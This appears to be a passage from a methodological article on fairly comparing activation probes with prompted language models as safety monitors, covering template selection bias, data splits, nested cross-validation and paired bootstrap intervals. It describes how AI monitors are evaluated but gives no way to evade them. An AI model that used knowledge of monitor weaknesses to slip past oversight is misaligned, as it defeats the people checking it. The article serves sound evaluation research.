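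The strength of the reply depends on the number of examples. The table lists how many are needed to keep the bias below a given level when the templates are equally good, each has an AUROC of 0.93, and the classes are balanced.

| Templates | Bias below 0.01, r = 0 | Bias below 0.01, r = 0.7 | Bias below 0.005, r = 0 | Bias below 0.005, r = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 760 | 230 | 3,000 | 910 |
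| 9 | 1,600 | 470 | 6,300 | 1,900 |
| 50 | 3,600 | 1,100 | 14,400 | 4,300 |

With four templates, the bias is at most about 0.005 on around 3,000 examples, whatever the correlation, and the researcher is right. On 86 examples, it can exceed the differences that probe studies report. With fifty templates, keeping the bias small takes thousands of examples, even if the templates' errors are highly correlated. A study that reports its result on an untouched test split doesn't have this bias in its final score, but it still needs enough development examples to choose a good template.

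The reply is much weaker when the developer chooses templates by their true positive rate at a 1% false positive rate. A split with 278 examples has 139 negatives, so a 1% limit allows only one false positive. The threshold then depends on the one or two highest-scoring negatives, and a single odd message can determine which of four templates the developer chooses.

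## A selection and comparison procedure, worked through with numbers

Researchers can control selection bias by deciding in advance what each labelled text will be used for. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* recommends dividing the texts into three parts. Researchers explore with 10–20% of the texts, reading the model's mistakes and rewriting prompts as often as they like. They then fix a list of candidate prompts and compare them on another 40–60%. They keep the remaining 20–30% for a single evaluation of the winner. The first two parts make up the development split, and the third is the test split.

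A comparison with a probe needs a larger test split than those shares provide, because the two methods may score almost the same. If a team tests on 600 of its 2,000 labelled messages, the 95% margin of error on the difference is about ±0.017, assuming AUROCs of 0.93 and a correlation of 0.7 between the two methods' errors. The gap of 0.013 in McKenzie and colleagues' paper would be too small to detect with that split, but they had 1,908 development examples and 6,461 test examples.

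### The steps

1. Divide the labelled data, keeping related texts in the same part. If a message is in the development split and its paraphrase is in the test split, the test partly repeats the development result.

2. Write the candidate templates before seeing any test results. A template written after reading the model's mistakes on the test split is fitted to those mistakes, even if nobody compares test scores.

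3. Fix the scoring rule and the metric. This includes the label words, the treatment of missing answers, the way of averaging over datasets and the rule for ties. Four templates, two scoring rules and three metrics would otherwise give 24 chances to find a favourable result. The guide also advises setting a target score in advance, so that researchers know when to stop refining. For a comparison with a probe, they can set the smallest difference that would change their decision, such as 0.01.

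4. Score every candidate on the same development examples, so that shared luck can't decide which template wins.

5. Choose a template separately for each model, since a format that suits one model may not suit another.

6. Freeze the choice, and record the exact model version. If the data or the model changes before the test, repeat steps 4 and 5. McKenzie's team skipped this after updating its datasets, which left some models with outdated templates.

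7. Run the test split once, with the frozen template and the frozen probe. If a software error forces a second run, correct the error, leave the template alone and report that it happened.

8. Publish the wording and development score of every candidate, including those dropped during exploration. Readers can then see how much the template mattered and how many attempts the winner had to beat.

### When there are too few labels for two splits

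With 300 labelled messages, setting some aside for testing may leave too few to choose a template. Nested cross-validation uses every message for both choosing and testing, but never for both in the same round. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) describes making all the choices in an inner loop and evaluating the selection procedure in an outer loop.

The developer divides the 300 messages into five folds of 60. For the first fold, the developer finds the template with the highest AUROC on the other 240 messages and records that template's AUROC on the fold's 60 messages. The developer repeats this for the other four folds and averages the five results. *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset* (2026) used five outer and five inner folds to avoid the winner's curse when choosing among many prediction methods.

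A fixed template needs no inner folds because it has nothing to train. The developer runs every template once on every message and calculates the rest from the stored scores. For a probe, the developer needs inner folds within the 240 messages to select the layer and regularisation, and then trains the probe on all 240. Using the same outer folds for both methods lets the developer compare them on the same messages.

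The developer should calculate AUROC within each fold and then average the results. If template A is selected for one fold and template C for another, pooling their scores would rank messages scored by A against messages scored by C. Each template adds its own constant to the log-odds, so the pooled AUROC could be low even if both templates rank messages well.

The averaged AUROC measures the whole procedure of picking the best of four templates with 240 labels. The developer can then use all 300 messages to pick the template to deploy, but shouldn't report that template's score on those messages as its performance.

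Leave-one-out cross-validation, in which each fold is a single message, is a poor choice for this comparison. *Distributional bias compromises leave-one-out cross-validation* (2024) shows that the method biases the evaluation of trained classifiers, and that nesting doesn't remove the bias. With 10 positives and 10 negatives, the 19 training examples include 9 positives when a positive is left out and 10 when a negative is left out. A probe that learned only the share of positives would score every positive below every negative, giving an AUROC of zero. A fixed template has no training set, so the bias would lower only the probe's AUROC.

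Nested results can also be hard to interpret. In *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), a probe on Qwen2-7B had an AUROC of 0.905 with nested cross-validation and 0.910 with ordinary cross-validation. On GPT-2-Large, the figures were 0.788 and 0.761. This comparison can't support the paper's conclusion that tuning did not inflate its AUROCs, because the ordinary figures come from one fixed setting, not the best of several, and so could not have been inflated by choosing the best setting.

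### When the monitor will face new kinds of text

A test split drawn from the same datasets as the development split doesn't measure how well a template will work in a new domain. To measure that, researchers can use leave-one-dataset-out evaluation for both methods. With six datasets, they use five to choose the template, train the probe and choose the probe's settings, then score both methods on the sixth.

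McKenzie's study held out Mental Health and Aya Redteaming for both methods, and the probes did badly on Mental Health and well on Aya Redteaming. An average over the two would hide this difference, so researchers should report each held-out dataset separately. The spread between datasets is a better guide to performance on an unfamiliar domain than the margin of error on their average.

### Treating the probe like the template

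Researchers should choose a probe's layer, pooling (how it combines tokens), regularisation and random seed as they choose the template, using the same metric on the development data, and freeze these choices before the test. The seed is easy to forget. If researchers train three probes that differ only in their seeds and report the best test score, they have selected a probe on the test data. Reporting the average of the three AUROCs avoids this.

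*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) applies the same rule to both methods. Its experiment on AgentDojo, a benchmark for AI agents that use tools, did not use test performance to choose the layer, pooling, template or threshold. The paper also reports compute use separately instead of assuming it was equal for both methods.

Equal tuning doesn't require equal numbers of candidates. Neighbouring layers tend to give similar scores, so ninety probe settings might cover less variation than four templates. A single setting can also have a large effect. When McKenzie's team fine-tuned Gemma-3-12B as another baseline, combining 4 small batches per weight update instead of 128 raised its development AUROC on ToolACE from below 0.7 to around 0.9. Both sides can use the same data, metric and stopping rule, and the paper can state how many candidates each had.

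Researchers often tune only one of the methods they compare. In *Beyond Linear Probes* (2025), probes outperformed much larger language models at recognising harmful requests. The researchers caution that they had not fine-tuned those models for this kind of data and had put little work into optimising the system prompt. The result is therefore stronger evidence against that prompt than against prompting in general.

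### How much the labels can shape each method

*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) proves that a choice made from data can overfit only to a limited extent if its description is short. Using the development labels to choose one of four templates gives a choice that takes only two bits to describe, whereas McKenzie's attention probe fits 16,384 weights, two for each number in an activation list.

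Akinwande, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding prompt engineering may not require rethinking generalization*, apply a bound of this kind to prompts. With k candidates and n labelled examples, the following holds for all candidates at once with a probability of at least 1 − δ:

true error rate ≤ measured error rate + √[(ln k + ln(1/δ)) / 2n].

For four templates, 1,908 examples and δ = 0.05, the square root is 0.034. For a single template it would be 0.028, so choosing among four adds only 0.006. If the developer instead trains the attention probe on those labels and stores each weight in 16 bits, there are 2^262,144 possible probes and the square root is 6.9, so the bound guarantees nothing because an error rate cannot exceed 1.

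The bound shows why a development split can be large enough for choosing a template but too small to give any such guarantee for a trained probe. It doesn't prove that the probe overfits, because regularisation and early stopping keep training away from most of those possible weights. It also applies to error rates, not AUROC. In image classification, Akinwande and colleagues found that prompts tuned on training data often did nearly as well on test data.

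The guarantee for prompts is also weak when labels are very scarce. With 20 examples, the square-root term for four templates is 0.33. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) notes that earlier work does not explain why prompts tuned on so few examples still do well on new ones.

The two-bit limit applies only if the researcher uses the labels for a single choice among four templates and nothing else. Five such choices can use up to ten bits of information from the labels. A researcher who reads the misclassified messages and writes new templates in response can use far more, which is a good reason to read errors on a separate exploration set.

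### Three questions with different fair baselines

"Is the probe better than prompting?" could mean at least three things, and each calls for a different baseline, so researchers should state which one they mean.

A comparison of the best each method can achieve should give both methods all the help available. For the prompted model, that includes a definition of the category, solved examples and perhaps written reasoning. The probe can have more training data and a question appended to the text. No search is exhaustive, so each result is a lower bound on what the method could do.

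How much of the model each classifier can read also matters. Spanioli and David (2026), in *GateWatch*, built small logic rules from interpretable features of a model's activations and compared them with a much larger probe on 24 tasks. The rules could use many layers and tokens, while the probe read one token at one layer. On average, the rules were 1.17 percentage points less accurate. When one version of the rules was limited to the same token and layer as the probe, it was 7.64 points less accurate. The 1.17-point gap is between the systems as a developer would deploy them, and the 7.64-point gap is between classifiers given the same information.

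A study that compares a probe and a prompted model with equal labels should give both the same labelled examples, including those used to choose the template or the layer. If the probe trains on 256 messages from the target setting, the prompted model should have the same 256 for choosing a template and for solved examples in the prompt. McKenzie's probe was also trained on synthetic texts labelled by GPT-4o, so the prompted model should be able to use those labelled texts too.

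*How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?* (2026) includes a zero-shot baseline in which the model answers a yes-or-no question about its own interaction. This baseline performed far worse than the trained monitors. Only the monitors had learned from labelled examples, so the gap reflects the value of both the labels and reading activations.

Comparing performance at equal computation is harder, because no prompted model uses as little computation as a probe. McKenzie and colleagues estimate that even a model with 1 billion parameters needs about 120,000 times as much computation per token as the attention probe. A comparison makes more sense at a larger budget, such as the computation needed to run a prompted Llama-3.1-8B on every conversation, which is about 11% of what Llama-3.3-70B would need. With that budget, a developer could instead run the probe on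 every conversation and the prompted 70-billion-parameter model on 11% of them, if those are of typical length. The fair comparison is between the small prompted model and this cascade. For language models that outperformed the probe, McKenzie and colleagues found that a cascade could typically match the model's performance with a third to a half of the computation.

### The gap of 0.013 on six test sets

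To see whether the prompted Llama-3.3-70B's lead of 0.013 over its probe could be due to chance, suppose that every AUROC is 0.93 and that half the examples in each dataset are positive. The table uses the standard error approximation from the discussion of selection bias.

| Test set | Examples | Standard error | Share of the variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic HH-RLHF | 2,984 | 0.005 | 2% |
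| ToolACE | 734 | 0.010 | 8% |
| MT Samples | 604 | 0.011 | 9% |
| MTS Dialog | 86 | 0.029 | 67% |
| Mental Health | 540 | 0.012 | 10% |
| Aya Redteaming | 1,513 | 0.007 | 4% |

The average of the six AUROCs has a standard error of

√(s₁² + s₂² + … + s₆²) / 6 = 0.0059.

MTS Dialog contributes about two thirds of the variance, because its 86 examples count for as much in the average as the 2,984 from HH-RLHF. If it had 600 examples, the standard error would fall to 0.0039. Leaving MTS Dialog out would help almost as much, but researchers would have to decide to do that before seeing its results.

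McKenzie's team chose the template on development data, so the 0.013 gap does not include bias from choosing on the test data. Choosing the best of four equally good templates on the test data could have raised the prompted model's score by up to about 0.006, nearly half the gap. With a correlation of 0.7 between the templates' errors, the increase would have been about 0.003.

The uncertainty in the gap depends on how correlated the two methods' errors are. If both averages have a standard error of s and their errors have a correlation of ρ, the gap has a standard error of s√(2(1 − ρ)).

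| Correlation ρ | Standard error of the difference | 95% interval for the gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0084 | −0.003 to 0.029 |
| 0.5 | 0.0059 | 0.001 to 0.025 |
| 0.7 | 0.0046 | 0.004 to 0.022 |

The interval excludes zero if the correlation is above about 0.37. A correlation that high seems likely, since both methods use the same language model on the same conversations, but the published averages don't include it. For Llama-3.1-8B, the probe led by 0.010, with AUROCs of about 0.88. The interval for that lead would exclude zero only if the correlation were above about 0.78, so the lead is much less certain.

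McKenzie's two averages for the prompted Llama-3.3-70B differ by 0.041, or about seven standard errors, and the difference is unexplained. It adds more uncertainty than sampling error does, so a precise interval wouldn't mean much until researchers explained it.

### Measuring the difference with a paired bootstrap

With the individual scores, researchers don't have to guess the correlation. A paired bootstrap estimates the uncertainty by repeatedly redrawing the test set:

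1. From each dataset, draw as many positives as it contains, at random and with replacement. Do the same for the negatives. Some messages will appear several times and others not at all.
2. Calculate the probe's AUROC and the prompted model's AUROC on the same drawn messages.
3. Average each method's AUROCs over the six datasets and subtract one average from the other.
4. Repeat this 10,000 times. The middle 95% of the differences is the interval.

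The pairing is in step 2, where both methods get the same draw. Suppose three draws give these averages:

| Draw | Prompted model | Probe | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.935 | 0.921 | 0.014 |
| 2 | 0.920 | 0.909 | 0.011 |
| 3 | 0.931 | 0.916 | 0.015 |

The second draw contains many hard messages, so both scores fall, but the difference between them hardly changes. If the researchers had drawn separate messages for each method, they might have compared the prompted model's 0.935 with the probe's 0.909, for a difference of 0.026, or its 0.920 with the probe's 0.921, for a difference of −0.001. This extra variation would have made the interval much too wide. *Design-Based Inference for the AUC with Complex Survey Data* (2026) gives the same reason for measuring the difference within each draw, which is that two AUROCs from one sample are correlated.

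Medical researchers have used the method for a similar comparison. *Automated grounding verification of AI statements about chest radiographs* (2026) compares a fine-tuned Qwen3-8B with the zero-shot version of the same model, computing the AUROC difference in each of 1,000 draws. *Rethinking Synthetic Rationale Supervision for Disease Prediction* (2026) uses a paired bootstrap for other metrics and the paired DeLong test for AUROC. The DeLong test calculates the covariance of the two AUROCs from the shared examples, without resampling.

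Drawing the positives and negatives separately ensures that every draw contains both, even when the dataset is small. *Report-Derived Labels, an Image Teacher and the Gap to Expert Labels* (2026) tested classifiers on 58 knee scans, and a draw could contain no positive or no negative scans for some finding. AUROC is undefined in that case, so the researchers skipped the finding in that draw. If test examples come in related groups, such as a vulnerable function and its fixed version, researchers should draw whole groups instead of individual examples.

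Simulations suggest that the paired bootstrap is about as sensitive as it should be. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) simulated differences that a test should detect 80% of the time, and the bootstrap's median detection rate was 79%. Those simulations compared average scores per prompt, so they only indirectly support using the bootstrap with AUROC.

The interval covers only the variation from which messages were sampled for the test sets. It treats the six datasets, the labels, the chosen template and the trained probe as fixed. To include variation from training, researchers can randomly choose among the probes trained with different seeds in each draw, though three seeds give only a rough estimate of that variation.

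### When the probe beats some templates and loses to others

After recording the main result, researchers may run the remaining templates on the test split too. This is legitimate if they use the scores to report how much the template matters, and not to replace the chosen template. Suppose the probe's test AUROC is 0.917 and the templates score as follows:

| Template | Development AUROC | Test AUROC | Lead over the probe |
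|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.925 | 0.928 | 0.011 |
| B | 0.915 | 0.909 | −0.008 |
| C (chosen) | 0.930 | 0.922 | 0.005 |
| D | 0.900 | 0.897 | −0.020 |

A fair way to report this result would be to write, "With the template chosen on development data, the prompted model's test AUROC was 0.005 higher than the probe's (95% interval −0.004 to 0.014), so we can't tell from this test which ranks examples better. Test AUROCs for the four templates ranged from 0.897 to 0.928, and the probe scored higher than two of the templates."

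It would be wrong to claim a lead of 0.011 for prompting, because that would mean choosing template A by its test score. The probe's wins over B and D don't show that it beats prompting either, since those two templates had already ranked last on the development data.

The four templates' scores span 0.031, which shows that wording matters for this model. If the templates were equally good, with a standard error of 0.0059 for each score and a correlation of 0.7 between their errors, chance alone would produce a range of about 0.007. The probe beat two of the four, but that doesn't mean it would beat half of all templates, because the four aren't a random sample.

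Even if the researchers had decided beforehand that a difference of less than 0.01 wouldn't matter, they couldn't call the two methods equivalent, because the interval reaches 0.014 in the prompted model's favor. The interval does rule out a lead of 0.01 for the probe. A developer considering the probe for its low cost would have to accept that it might rank messages slightly worse than the prompted model.
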